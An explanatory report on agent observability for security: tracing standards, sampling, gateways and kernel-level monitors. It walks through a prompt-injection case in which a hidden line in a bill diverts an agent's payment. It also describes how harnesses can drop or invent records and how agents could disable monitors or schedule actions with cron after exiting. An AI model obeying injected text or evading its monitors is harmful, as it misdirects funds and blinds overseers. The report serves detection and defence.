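# Observability of AI agent platforms and its use in security

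## What agent observability is and why security depends on it

Observability is the ability to work out what is happening inside a running system from the data it sends out. This data is called telemetry, and IBM lists its usual forms as metrics, events, logs and traces. Engineers developed the practice to keep websites, databases and other conventional software running. They now apply it to AI agents, which read documents, send email, change files and make payments on people's behalf. Agent observability depends on records that let people work out what an agent did, under whose authority and under which rules.

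Security depends on these records because an agent can do serious harm without anyone breaking in, using only permissions it properly holds. The harmful action can look exactly like the agent's normal work. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance lists accountability as its own category of risk, alongside privileges, design and configuration, behaviour and structure. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, named "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the document.

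### Agents, tool calls and why runs differ

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. The model, usually a large language model, only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names an outside function or service, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment, and gives the values to pass to it (its arguments). Ordinary software picks up the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from at each step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its standing instructions and the user's task, then responds with tool calls. After the tools run, the model either calls more tools or writes a final reply.

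The harness is the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as putting steps in order, checking outputs and handling failures. An agent platform is software, or a cloud service, for building, running and managing agents. It typically supplies a harness, connections to tools and storage for records. The harness also does the recording, which matters a good deal for security. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code that calls the tools on the model's behalf also writes down what happened.

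Two runs of the same request can take different steps. A language model picks each token at random from a weighted set of possibilities, so chance affects everything it writes, including tool calls. Once two runs make different calls, they read different results, which can make their later steps differ even more. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* also lists retrieved material, tool outputs and the decisions of safety rules among the things that change an agent's behaviour.

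Yagubyan measured how much an agent's behavior varies because of the model alone, using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The study ran each of 19 tasks ten times on each of six models from 2024 and 2025, for 1,140 runs in all. To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. If an agent reads an email, opens a file and pays in one run but skips the file in another, the two runs score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average was 0.87, so the order of tools was fairly stable. For arguments, the score was the share of name-and-value pairs that two calls had in common. It averaged only 0.69, and fell to 0.52 when the request was vague. The final replies matched word for word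 less than 5% of the time.

Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in arguments and task failure, and judged the variation benign. That seems right where the varying arguments were search phrases, date formats and message wording. It would be a bad assumption for payments, where one of the arguments is the account number. A record of the tool's name without its arguments would look the same whether or not the money went to the right account. The variation also means that an investigator cannot simply rerun the request, as programmers do with conventional software, and expect to see what happened the first time.

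### Metrics, logs and traces

A metric is a number tracked over time, such as calls per minute, the share of calls that fail, or the average delay. Metrics take little storage and are good at showing that something has changed across thousands of runs, but they don't describe any single run. A log is a series of dated entries, one for each event, such as a user signing in, a file opening, or a payment going out. An audit log is a log that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what to which resource and when.

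A trace links all the steps, or spans, of one run, from the user's request to the final reply. A plain log lacks these links. If an agent is handling forty requests at once, its log may contain forty document reads and forty payments in jumbled order, and someone has to guess which document led to which payment. Microsoft similarly says that without a trace, a developer has to guess which step went wrong.

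### Prompt injection and a misdirected payment

Prompt injection diverts an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. It works because the model receives everything as text in one context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes the typical setting, in which an honest user makes a reasonable request, but a document contains text that the user never wrote and the agent treats as part of the request. Any outside source can carry such text, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives web search as an example.

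Criminals have begun to aim the technique at payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of false invoices that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The invoices were for around $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. A person who opened one saw an ordinary fraud attempt, but it also contained an instruction for any agent reading the mailbox, hidden in white text one pixel high and in characters that do not display.

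In a simple example, a firm has an accounts agent that can read bills, look up suppliers and send payments. The firm's rules let it pay any bill up to $5,000 without a second approval. A user in the accounts department asks it to pay a supplier's bill for $4,200. A fraudster has intercepted the bill and added a hidden line, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the money should go to the account ending 7302. The supplier's real account, which the firm has on file, ends 1180. The agent opens the bill, follows the hidden line and calls the payment tool with the account ending 7302. The payment goes through, and the agent tells the user that it has paid the bill.

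The payment system's log has a new entry: the time, the accounts agent, $4,200, the account ending 7302, success. Every item is accurate. The firm's agent used its own credentials, had permission to pay, and stayed under the limit. The metrics look healthy too, since the call was quick and nothing failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes this as a way around authorisation. The fraudster got the agent to use its genuine authority for the wrong person, without ever obtaining a password or a permission. The text of the bill reveals the fraud, but the payment system never received it. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe the same gap at the monitoring company Datadog, where application logs could contain an agent's final call without the prompt or retrieved content that led to it.

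The same entry could also come from a run with no fraud. The agent might have misread a poor scan, the user might have typed the wrong account, or the supplier might really have changed banks. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) notes that prompt injection and honest error are hard to tell apart afterwards unless the record covers how the agent reached its decision. Agents also take unauthorised actions without an attacker. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, in which an agent that already had the correct data on the local machine uploaded it to a public website because its browser tool needed a web address to cite.

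### Five questions for an investigator

Someone who looks into the payment the next morning will want to answer five questions, adapted from a list for auditors in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

1. What did the agent do? The answer needs every tool call with its arguments, including calls that failed. If a control had refused a first attempt at the payment and the agent had then tried again with different details, the successful call alone would give a misleading picture.
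2. On what input did it act? Here that means the bill as the agent read it, hidden line included. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated input may exist only for a short time and not survive the incident. Had the bill been a web page, the fraudster could have restored the clean version within the hour, so the firm needs a copy from the moment of reading.
3. For whom did it act? The investigator has to get from the payment back to the user who asked for it. That gets harder when one agent hands work to another, because a log may name only the agent that made the last call.
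4. Under which rule did the payment go through? The $5,000 limit is part of the answer, in the version that was in force that day, and so is any approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an approval has to cover the arguments that fix an action's effect, such as the recipient. A user who clicked "yes" to paying the bill did not thereby approve the account ending 7302.
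5. Can the investigator trust the record? This depends on who wrote it, who could have changed it since, and what it might have left out.

### Debugging records and security evidence

Developers keep many agent records to find faults, and a partial record is often enough for that. They can drop bulky fields, keep one run in a hundred, delete everything after a week, and rerun the task if something is missing. An investigator has to explain a single past run, perhaps to a bank or a court, and perhaps to someone who disputes the explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the standard that actions stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". To meet it, a record has to be complete, attributable and protected.

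A log can be incomplete because it lacks a single field. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events the log holds. For example, if the firm also required payments to go only to accounts on file, a log without account numbers would not show whether the agent had complied.

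Whole events can also be missing from an agent's record. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used open-source coding agent, and kept a separate record outside it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened on 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and all 19 records looked complete. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but nothing inside a record showed whether it was one of the 33. A record can also be too coarse. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a script which reads the user's secret keys and uploads them. The agent's own log contains one command, and doesn't show which files were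 read or where they were sent.

An attributable entry ties an action to a particular agent and to the person or service behind it. A shared account is enough to prevent this. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a mail system shows an email that is missing from the agent's log. A person might also have used the sending account, so it is impossible to tell from the available records who sent the email. Similarly, if the firm's payment tool logs every agent and every clerk under the name "accounts", the investigator cannot tell from that log who made the $4,200 payment.

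Protection means that nobody can alter or delete entries unnoticed, but it does not ensure that the entries were accurate when written. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. To catch an omission or an invention, an investigator needs a second record that the agent's own software did not write. For the payment, the bank's statement would serve, but it would not show what the bill contained.

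### Observing and preventing

Observability alone does not stop an agent from taking a harmful action. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls observability tools "inherently retrospective" because they collect data for later inspection and do not directly influence the agent while it runs. In the payment case, a check between the agent and the bank would prevent the payment by refusing any account not on file. Li and colleagues classify good records as a detective control that complements preventive measures, such as giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

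Nian and colleagues argue that firms need records even when they invest in prevention, because a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and when a person overrides the check, someone will later ask who did so and why. Their own tests give this some support. A filter that examined each tool call before it ran stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The filter may miss attacks unlike those 48, and staff have to sort out the harmless calls it flags, so they need records to investigate both kinds of mistake. The same filter logged every decision it made, which suggests that a firm need not pay for prevention and record-keeping separately.

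*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that more observability can appear to close a gap in accountability even when no one gains the authority to intervene or obtain repair. The accounts department could have a complete trace of its $4,200 payment, including the hidden line in the bill, and still lose the money if nobody reads the trace in time or nobody who reads it has the authority to ask the bank to recall the transfer.

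## How a trace records an agent's run

A tracing library inside the agent's software builds the trace while the agent works. When a request arrives, the library generates a random trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits and attaches it to every step that follows. It records each step as a span, which has its own 16-digit identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent), a name, start and end times, and a set of descriptive fields. The first span, called the root, has no parent.

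The library sends each span after its step ends. A trace store collects the spans, which may arrive out of order and from several machines, then builds the tree by matching parent identifiers.

### The payment as a span tree

The accounts agent's $4,200 payment might produce the seven spans below, which all have the trace identifier `7d3e0b5a91c84f26a0e2c6d91f5b3847`. The table shortens the span identifiers to four digits and gives times in seconds after 09:14:02.

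| Span | Identifier | Parent | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent accounts-agent` | 5c1e | none | 0.00 | 9.40 |
| `chat` | 82af | 5c1e | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| `execute_tool read_bill` | 19d0 | 5c1e | 2.12 | 2.60 |
| `chat` | e47b | 5c1e | 2.65 | 5.90 |
| `execute_tool send_payment` | 3b6f | 5c1e | 5.92 | 7.30 |
| `POST /payments` (payment service) | c208 | 3b6f | 6.01 | 7.22 |
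| `chat` | 6a95 | 5c1e | 7.35 | 9.35 |

The `chat` spans are calls to the model. In the first, the model generated a tool call to read the bill. In the second, with the bill's text in its context, it generated a tool call to make the payment, and in the third it wrote its reply to the user. Real traces have the same structure. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and `chat` and `execute_tool` spans underneath.

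Developers mostly use such a tree to find delays. The five spans directly under the root add up to 9.16 of its 9.40 seconds, so the harness used 0.24 seconds. The payment tool took 1.38 seconds, including 1.21 in the payment service.

The tree shows an investigator that the agent read a bill and then sent a payment in the same run, but not that the bill caused the payment. A parent link shows which step started which, and here the root started both tools, so `read_bill` and `send_payment` are siblings in the tree. Any influence the bill had on the payment passed through the model's context. If the agent had read three bills before paying, the tree alone would not show which one supplied the account number.

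### Passing context to another machine

The payment service runs on its own machine, with its own tracing library, which has no way of knowing that a request belongs to trace `7d3e…`. The caller therefore sends a short line of text along with the request, in a format called W3C Trace Context. On a web request it travels in a header named `traceparent`. For the payment it would read:

`00-7d3e0b5a91c84f26a0e2c6d91f5b3847-3b6f20c9d17e845a-01`

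The first part is the format version, the second is the trace identifier, and the third is the full identifier of the calling span, `send_payment`. The last part holds flags, and the final 1 means that the caller is recording this run. The payment service copies the trace identifier onto its own span and enters `3b6f…` as the parent, which places that span correctly in the tree. When spans come from different machines, parent links are a better guide to order than timestamps because their clocks may be out of sync.

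Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. MCP messages don't always travel as web requests, so there may be no header to use. Several toolkits solved this by putting the same `traceparent` text in a part of the message called `_meta`, and the MCP project later documented their solution in a proposal with final status. An example in the proposal shows the text in a weather request, next to the tool's name and arguments.

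Trace context is useful for joining records, but it doesn't authenticate the sender. Because it is unsigned plain text, any program that can send a request to the payment service can put any trace identifier in the header.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies tracing libraries, a common format for sending telemetry, and agreed names for what the telemetry contains. The project calls these names semantic conventions, and the fields for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`. The names matter as much as the format because, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

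Four of the operations concern agents directly, including `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` for setting up an agent, usually on a remote service, and `invoke_agent` for calling one. An `invoke_agent` span has the kind `CLIENT` if the agent runs as a separate service and `INTERNAL` if it runs inside the same program. `execute_tool` is for running a tool.

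The fourth, `invoke_workflow`, covers a coordinated process that several agents carry out together. A later version of the text limits it to software that can distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, a toolkit in which developers assemble agents into a "crew", should use it. Google's ADK treats the coordinator as another agent, so it should use `invoke_agent`. Two firms with nearly identical arrangements of agents can therefore have correct traces that look different.

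The table lists the main fields and how strongly the April 2026 text calls for them.

| Field | Content | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The operation, such as `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The company or service providing the model | Required on model and agent spans |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `.name`, `.version` | Which agent ran | Where applicable or available |
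| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation the run belongs to | Where available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the software asked for | Where available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `.output_tokens` | Amount of text in and out | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which tool, and which call to it | Recommended |
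| `error.type` | The kind of failure | Required after a failure |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `.result` | What the tool received and returned | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text that went into and came out of the model | Opt-in |

These requirements are low for security purposes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one field for a successful tool call, the operation name, so a span could meet the April rules without identifying the tool. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that follows the conventions, the later version 1.41 requires the span's name to include the tool's name. The recording software fills in the provider field from the information it has, which may be wrong because one company's interface can pass requests on to another company's model. None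 of the `gen_ai` fields identifies the person whose authority the agent was using.

The model's output message contains an identifier for each tool call it requests, and the `execute_tool` span can record the same identifier. If the span recorded it and the firm kept the messages, an investigator can trace the payment to the exact model reply containing the request, and from there to the input the model received.

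### Why prompts and outputs are optional

OpenTelemetry tells library developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user switches this on, because the text is often sensitive and often large. It also mentions the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to control access to operational data and users' data separately. An accounts agent's prompts contain bank details and whatever else is in the mailbox, so copying them into a system that every developer can search creates another risk.

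But by default, the trace would contain the seven spans with their times, the model's name and the token counts, but not the $4,200 amount, the account ending 7302 or the hidden line in the bill. The payment system's one-line log entry has more information about where the money went.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep more. The firm can record the text directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the store complies with them. Or the firm can put the text in separate storage and record only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or high volume, since that storage can have its own access rules. But it hadn't yet settled on a common way to write the references, so one vendor's tool may not be able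 to follow references written by another's.

Even a firm that opts in may not get the whole text, because libraries may let users filter or truncate messages and trace stores often limit the size of a field. If a long bill has an instruction near the end, the trace could lose that instruction. Traces of document searches may also lack the text. The conventions include a field for retrieved documents but require only an identifier and a relevance score for each one, which don't show what the agent retrieved if someone has since replaced the document.

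### How sampling drops runs

Tracing every run of a busy system is expensive, so many firms keep only a sample. The usual method, head sampling, decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. The tracing library picks traces at random, for example one in a hundred. It passes each decision to other services in the flags of the trace context, so that they keep or drop the same runs. This sample is enough to measure typical delays and error rates.

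A sample of traces is rarely enough for an investigator. If one trace in a hundred is kept, there is a 99% chance that the trace of the $4,200 payment is gone. If the fraudster's bills had diverted ten runs, the chance of having at least one of the ten traces would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With 69 diverted runs, the chance would be about 50%.

Head sampling also can't easily favour the runs that matter, because the decision comes before the agent has done anything. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply when it opens an `invoke_agent` span, so that a sampler can use them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These would be the same whether the agent went on to answer a harmless question about a bill or divert a payment.

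Tail sampling decides whether to keep a run after it ends and its spans have been collected. A common rule is to keep every run that failed or took unusually long, but this would discard the payment run, which succeeded in nine seconds. A rule to keep every run that called `send_payment` would retain it. Tail sampling can therefore serve security if someone lists every sensitive tool in advance. The sampler also has to hold all the spans until it decides, which is awkward for agents that run for hours.

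Firms that store the text separately can partly avoid the losses from sampling. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to pass messages to the storage code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A firm could then keep the bill and the payment request from every run, but the times and the tree of spans for only one run in a hundred. For investigating fraud, this seems more useful than keeping the times and the tree for every run but the text for only one in a hundred.

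### The status of the standard

Wang, who works for the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, writes that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Wang, the repository still marks them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The Development status means that names and definitions can still change.

OpenTelemetry's pages support Wang's account of the move. In April, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gave the status as Development and said OpenTelemetry would update its transition plan before declaring anything stable. OpenTelemetry opened the separate repository on 5 May. By 28 November, *Gen AI*, the list of fields in the main conventions, marked every current field as "Moved", and on 1 December *Moved* directed readers to the new repository. Neither of the last two pages gives a stability status or mentions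 a stable release. The conventions were probably unfinished in late August, and OpenTelemetry appears not to have announced since then that they are finished.

Changes to the AI conventions have already been large enough to affect old records. Greptime lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also reorganised how messages are stored, because the earlier design produced a separate event for each message, which made long conversations hard to search. OpenTelemetry has also renamed the token count fields and removed `gen_ai.prompt` without a direct replacement.

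To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry asked libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep doing so by default and to offer the newer names as an option. A firm's trace store can therefore contain both sets of names if only some teams have changed the setting. A search for the new name will miss the old records without warning. Recording the version of the conventions with the data takes little effort and would let an investigator know later which names to search for.

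### AgentTrace and its three kinds of record

Researchers have proposed richer records than the conventions require. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, February 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent's run without changes to the agent's code. The package divides the records into three kinds, which the paper calls surfaces.

Operational records cover the agent's own function calls. The package wraps each of the agent's public functions. The wrapper records the start of the call with a summary of its arguments, runs the original function, then records the duration and a summary of the result. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on as usual.

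Cognitive records cover the exchange with the model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning the model writes out. The package finds this reasoning by looking for markers around it, or for fields with names such as "plan" or "reflection". If a reply has neither, the package extracts no reasoning. The package doesn't address whether written reasoning is a faithful account of why the model acted.

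Contextual records cover traffic with outside systems such as websites, databases and file stores. AgentTrace collects these records mostly through OpenTelemetry's existing add-ons for common programming libraries.

All three share an outer format with a unique identifier, the kind of record, the trace and span identifiers, and a timestamp. In the payment case, the call to `send_payment` would be operational, the model's stated reason for paying would be cognitive, and the web request to the payment service would be contextual. The shared identifiers would let an investigator read the three records together, which is an improvement over three unconnected logs and over a default OpenTelemetry trace with no text.

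AlSayyad and colleagues argue that the overhead is minimal because a successful call usually produces only two events and the package exports them in batches. This is plausible for most agents, since model calls take seconds, but the paper reports no measurements of delay or storage. It also reports no test of whether the records help anyone detect an attack or explain a failure.

Some design choices also suit debugging better than gathering evidence. A summary of the arguments may leave out the account number. A recording failure never stops the agent, so a payment would go ahead even if it wasn't recorded. However, the package writes records to a local file when it cannot send them to the OpenTelemetry store.

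Recording the start of a call separately leaves evidence of the call even if the program crashes before the call ends. OpenTelemetry libraries normally send a span only after it ends, so if the agent's program crashes halfway through a payment, neither the `send_payment` span nor the root span reaches the store. AgentTrace would already have written a line to a local file showing that the call had begun.

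### Where traces break

A trace most often breaks because context is lost. If the server that runs the payment tool ignores `traceparent`, it starts a new trace with a new identifier, and the payment service's span becomes the root of that trace. Both traces look complete. An investigator has to match them by time, and with forty requests running at once there may be several possible matches.

MCP's rule about `_meta` makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because someone still has to link the server's spans to the client's trace. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, part of the Ruby toolkit's documentation, guarantees only that the context arrives unchanged, so developers have to pass it to their tracing library themselves. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to modify private parts of version 1 of the official Python package to make the link. Version 2 passes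 the context on natively, but firms that haven't upgraded may have disconnected traces without knowing it.

A trace can also omit a tool entirely. Application code often runs tools directly, and automatic recording misses those calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. If developers forget, the trace may contain no `execute_tool` span for any of the tool's calls, so a missing span is weak evidence that an action didn't happen.

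Retries can also make a trace confusing. Suppose the payment service is slow, so the agent's software times out and sends the request again. Some libraries record the whole tool call as one span, so the trace shows one payment although the service received two requests. Others record each attempt, so the trace has one span with the error type `timeout` and one that succeeded. Even then, both payments may have gone through, because a timeout means only that no answer came back in time. The bank's records can show whether the money left twice, but the trace cannot. Two spans with the same call identifier suggest that the software repeated a single request, while a new identifier suggests that the model asked again.

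Sub-agents in other systems leave larger gaps in the trace. If the accounts agent asks another company's agent to verify a supplier, the firm's trace has an `invoke_agent` span of perhaps forty seconds with no child spans. To fill the gap, the other company would have to accept the trace context, record its own agent's steps, and let the firm read them. Companies have obvious reasons not to share their agents' prompts and tool calls, so investigators will often have to request these records afterwards, when they may no longer exist.

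Even within one firm, a single task can produce several traces. A user might ask for a payment in one message and confirm it an hour later in another, and each message may start its own trace. The conversation identifier is meant to link these traces. Honeycomb, an observability company, requires it on every span in a conversation to group an agent's traces. OpenTelemetry calls for it only when it is available, and developers whose own code manages the conversation may have to add it themselves.

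Incompatible field names can break a trace that is otherwise complete. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared how closely more than a dozen toolkits followed the conventions as of May 2026. Langfuse and OpenInference converted the standard names into their own. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including token counts. An alert for runs above 5,000 tokens could then fire on a run of 900, because "900" comes after "5000" when compared as text. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as extra fields instead of giving them their own spans, so a search for `execute_tool` spans would find no payments. Groves calls the ranking personal and works for Datadog, which sells a competing product, but anyone can check the mismatches by looking at the spans.

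These faults rarely produce an error message. Groves warns that a mismatched name shows up as a zero on a dashboard, which can look as if agents made no payments that day. Some toolkits now produce OpenTelemetry spans themselves, so a firm that still has an older add-on installed may record every step twice and count one payment as two. Groves advises against trusting a vendor's claim of compatibility and recommends inspecting the raw spans or checking them with Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for comparing telemetry with the conventions. For the accounts agent, a firm could have the agent send a small test payment to an account the firm controls and check whether the amount and account number appear in the trace.

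## Where events are captured and what the main platforms record by default

Software can record an agent's action at four capture points: in the agent's own code, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system of the machine the agent runs on, and at the service that carries out the action. The capture point affects what a record can contain and whether a misbehaving agent could alter the record or avoid being recorded. An agent platform's default settings partly determine which capture points are used, and a firm cannot later record a run that the defaults left out.

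### The agent's own code

OpenTelemetry traces mostly come from the agent's own code. The harness assembles the model's context and receives the model's replies, so a tracing library in the harness can record the user's request, the bill with its hidden line, the model's reply and the resulting tool call under one trace identifier. All of this text is easier to capture in the harness than at any other capture point.

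Coverage gets much worse once a tool starts another program. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a shell command in an agent's trace doesn't prove that the corresponding program ran.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, ran the same job under Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, and under their own monitor in the operating system. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A program that the agent had not started then read the file. Langfuse recorded the agent's own steps, but not the script's file operations or the later read. Cui and colleagues attribute this to where the tracing code was, not to a fault in Langfuse. Langfuse can link components that pass on a trace context, but an ordinary file doesn't carry one to the next program that reads it.

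The agent's code can also affect these records more easily than any other records. Tracing usually runs in the same program as the harness, with the same permissions, so faulty or malicious code in that program can drop or invent entries. Dai and colleagues' altered harness did both. An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to edit its own tracing settings.

### A gateway

A gateway can record each tool call that passes through it, including the arguments, the result, the time and the credentials used. For the $4,200 payment, it could record the account ending 7302. If the agent also opened the bill through the gateway, the log could include the bill's text. The gateway runs as a separate program, so an agent can't rewrite the log without administrative access to the gateway.

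The gateway doesn't record calls that bypass it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tools commonly built into agent software, including a shell, file readers and web fetchers. These don't need an MCP server, so a gateway for MCP tools would normally miss them. If the accounts agent had a shell and the payment service's password, it could pay a bill without the gateway recording anything. The firm could prevent this by keeping the password in the gateway and having the payment service refuse requests from anywhere else.

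A gateway also can't record what happens inside a tool. King and colleagues describe a tampered MCP package that does the job the user asked for but also reads the user's credentials and sends them to an attacker. The gateway's log would show a normal call and response.

### The operating system

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record what an agent's tools did on the machine even if nobody added tracing code to them. Recent monitors for Linux use eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

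A list of system calls doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, therefore combined system calls with the agent's exchanges with the model. Those exchanges travel over the network in encrypted form, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's machine, at the library functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text. It then uses three clues to link a model's reply to later system calls:

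- The call came from the agent's process or from one that it started, directly or indirectly.
- The call followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The call's arguments match something in the reply, such as a file name or web address.

A second language model then reads the linked events and looks for signs of an attack or a fault.

In one test, an agent had to build a C program, and the project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the records contained enough for the second model to flag the run as an attack. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often harmless runs triggered false alarms, so it is hard to say how useful the alerts would be day to day.

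On three programming tasks, AgentSight made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, take 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured AgentSight again on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and found 1.7%, 2.5% and 4.5%, which also averages 2.9%. The match is partly luck, since both groups ran each task only three to five times and agents vary from run to run. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, a task finished 0.1% faster with a reduced version of their own monitor switched on. Still, a slowdown of a few percent seems well supported for this kind of work.

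AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it misses actions that the agent sets up for later. Bao and colleagues give the example of a hijacked agent that writes a malicious script and uses cron, the Linux scheduler, to run it every hour. When the script runs, it connects to the attacker. By then the agent may have exited, cron is not its descendant, and the time window has long since closed.

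Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to handle such cases. It gives each new prompt a number inside the kernel, passes the number to every process the agent starts, and attaches it to the files those processes write. When cron's process opens the script, the process picks up the number, so its connection to the attacker has the same number as the original prompt. Bao and colleagues used AgentLoupe to trace the cron attack and another attack in which one session planted a malicious command in a project file and a later session ran it.

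AgentLoupe slowed Bao and colleagues' three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Labels can also spread to processes that read a labelled file but have nothing to do with the attack. They have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one, which an investigator would need to know before relying on it.

Agent-Warden marks files in a similar way but doesn't record prompts. Cui and colleagues tested two versions of it on two types of processor, and it reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of each combination. It slowed a synthetic load of file and process operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. It misses some file access, including access to files that a program maps into memory, and it doesn't follow network connections. It keeps its marks only in memory, so an attacker could break the chain by scheduling a script to run after the next restart.

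Monitors that check only at intervals miss more events. ExecWeave has a version that works without special kernel access by repeatedly listing the running processes. When Wong and Chen tested it on processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds each, it caught 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 when it checked every 500. It also made three test jobs take 62%, 85% and 409% longer. The highest figure came from a job that normally takes under a tenth of a second, so start-up time probably explains much of it. The percentages would be smaller in a typical agent run, which includes long waits for a model that these jobs did not have.

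If a process goes unrecorded, an investigator may blame the wrong one. ExecWeave links a command in the agent's trace to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. When Wong and Chen omitted the real process from the record but kept a similar one, this rule could link the command to the wrong process.

An agent can't easily change kernel records, but one with full administrator rights could switch off the monitor, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the protection when they call this boundary "tamper-proof". Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has no control over the kernel. King and colleagues ran their monitor in the same container (an isolated environment for running software) as the agent, where a malicious agent could in principle have detached it. Prompts are easier to hide than system calls. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read prompts through functions in particular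 encryption libraries, so they may miss them if an agent uses a different library.

Kernel records also cover only the machine on which they are collected. Wong and Chen note that local monitoring can show a call to a remote MCP server but not what the server did next. On a managed cloud platform, customers usually can't install a kernel monitor because the provider controls the machines.

### Comparing application and kernel records

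King and colleagues tested how much application and kernel records reveal about attacks, using 4,047 agent sessions and 12 kinds of attack. The application records contained descriptions of the available tools, the user's prompt and the transcript, while the kernel records contained the system calls. Ten detectors, ranging from simple statistical models to language models, used one kind of record or both.

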